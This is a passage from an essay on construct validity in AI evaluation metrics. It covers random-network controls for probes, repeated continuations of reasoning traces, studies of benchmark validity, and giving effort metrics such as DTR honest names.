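If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p = 4/101, or about .04. One demonstration used probes to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. Another demonstration used probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names. A probe on the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers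 raised it slightly. The trained layers had therefore added something, but most of what the probe found was already in the input.

A difficulty probe needs the same control. If it ranks problems with a correlation of .87 in the trained model and .80 in models with random weights, most of its success comes from the words of the question. For DTR, the random models would have to read responses that the trained model wrote, because they cannot write sensible ones. If DTR still separated right answers from wrong ones, it would be picking up features of the text. Doing better in the trained model than in random ones shows only that the trained weights affect a score, not that the score measures what its name claims.

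Researchers can also stop a model partway through a trace, save its state, and continue from there many times. Suppose a metric scores "work remaining" as high at token 300 of one trace and low at token 300 of another trace on the same problem. They could continue each trace from that point 100 times and compare the average number of further tokens. Averaging removes most of the random variation between runs, and using the same problem removes differences in topic and difficulty. Bulut found that such differences accounted for the apparent success of an early-trace probe.

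Repeated continuations also make it easier to tell whether cutting a passage from a trace changes the answer. If the model reaches its usual answer in 70 of 100 continuations with the passage and 40 of 100 without it, the difference of 30 percentage points is about 4.5 times its standard error.

### How AI research now treats validity

Concern about validity has grown quickly in AI research, mostly about benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. The review's recommendations include defining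 the phenomenon precisely, controlling for unrelated skills such as following a required answer format, and checking whether a model's errors come from something the benchmark was not meant to test.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Two benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", often ranked the models no more similarly than two with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge". Sometimes benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. One accuracy score meant to measure social bias ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did.

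The overlap between reasoning and knowledge doesn't prove that they are the same ability, since developers usually improve both at once. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that statistical methods for extracting capabilities from benchmark scores often produce a proxy for model size. Almost any two metrics, including effort metrics, could correlate across models of very different sizes, so it is safer to correlate them across problems within a single model.

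Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists study, and that debates about what a concept means should be separate from debates about how to measure it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies with a rubric close to the list of requirements above. To get the best grade on construct validity, a study must define its concept precisely, show that its measure agrees with related measures where these exist, separate the concept from neighbouring ones, and test other explanations. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

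It is reasonable to expect stronger evidence for a metric of demand or effort than for most benchmarks. Anyone with access to a model can set the number of steps in a problem or the length of a trace and check whether the metric changes accordingly. Benchmarks of reasoning ability cannot be tested this way because nobody can set a model's reasoning ability to a chosen level.

### Would these standards block useful tools?

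A developer might object that a metric that already works shouldn't need all these tests. Think@n, which uses DTR to choose which responses to finish, saves about half the tokens whether or not DTR measures effort. Few useful tools would reach users if each one needed eight conditions, random networks and a table of correlations.

The tests a metric needs depend on what the developer claims. "Responses with a high score are more often right" is a prediction, so researchers need to test it on new questions, compare the score with simple alternatives such as length or a random choice, and repeat the test when the model changes. The first two of the six requirements don't apply. Researchers may define the score by success and tune it on accuracy, provided they test it on different data. They also don't have to show that it is separate from entropy or wordiness, because a score that detects wordiness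 can still predict which responses are right.

"Responses with a high score took more effort" is a claim about measurement, and people will draw conclusions from it that aren't justified if the score only predicts accuracy. Suppose a company trains a model until its "effort" score falls by 30% with no loss of accuracy, and announces that the model now finds the problems easier. The training may have changed only the model's style. Or suppose a safety team assumes that a model with a low "deliberation" score cannot have planned anything complicated. A score that is excellent for choosing answers could be useless here, because the team needs to know whether low values rule out complicated planning, not just whether they go with mistakes.

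Tests of prediction need safeguards against false positives too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* judges explanations by their usefulness, but points out that a test of usefulness can mislead if it has no control and no estimate of uncertainty. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, and notes that many controls take little compute, since shuffling the labels or scrambling one layer requires no retraining.

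A developer who doesn't want to run the full set of tests can choose a plainer name. "Late-settling share" describes what DTR computes, and "predicted failure rate" describes what many difficulty probes are trained to output. People could still use either tool under its new name, and researchers could later test whether it measures effort or demand.
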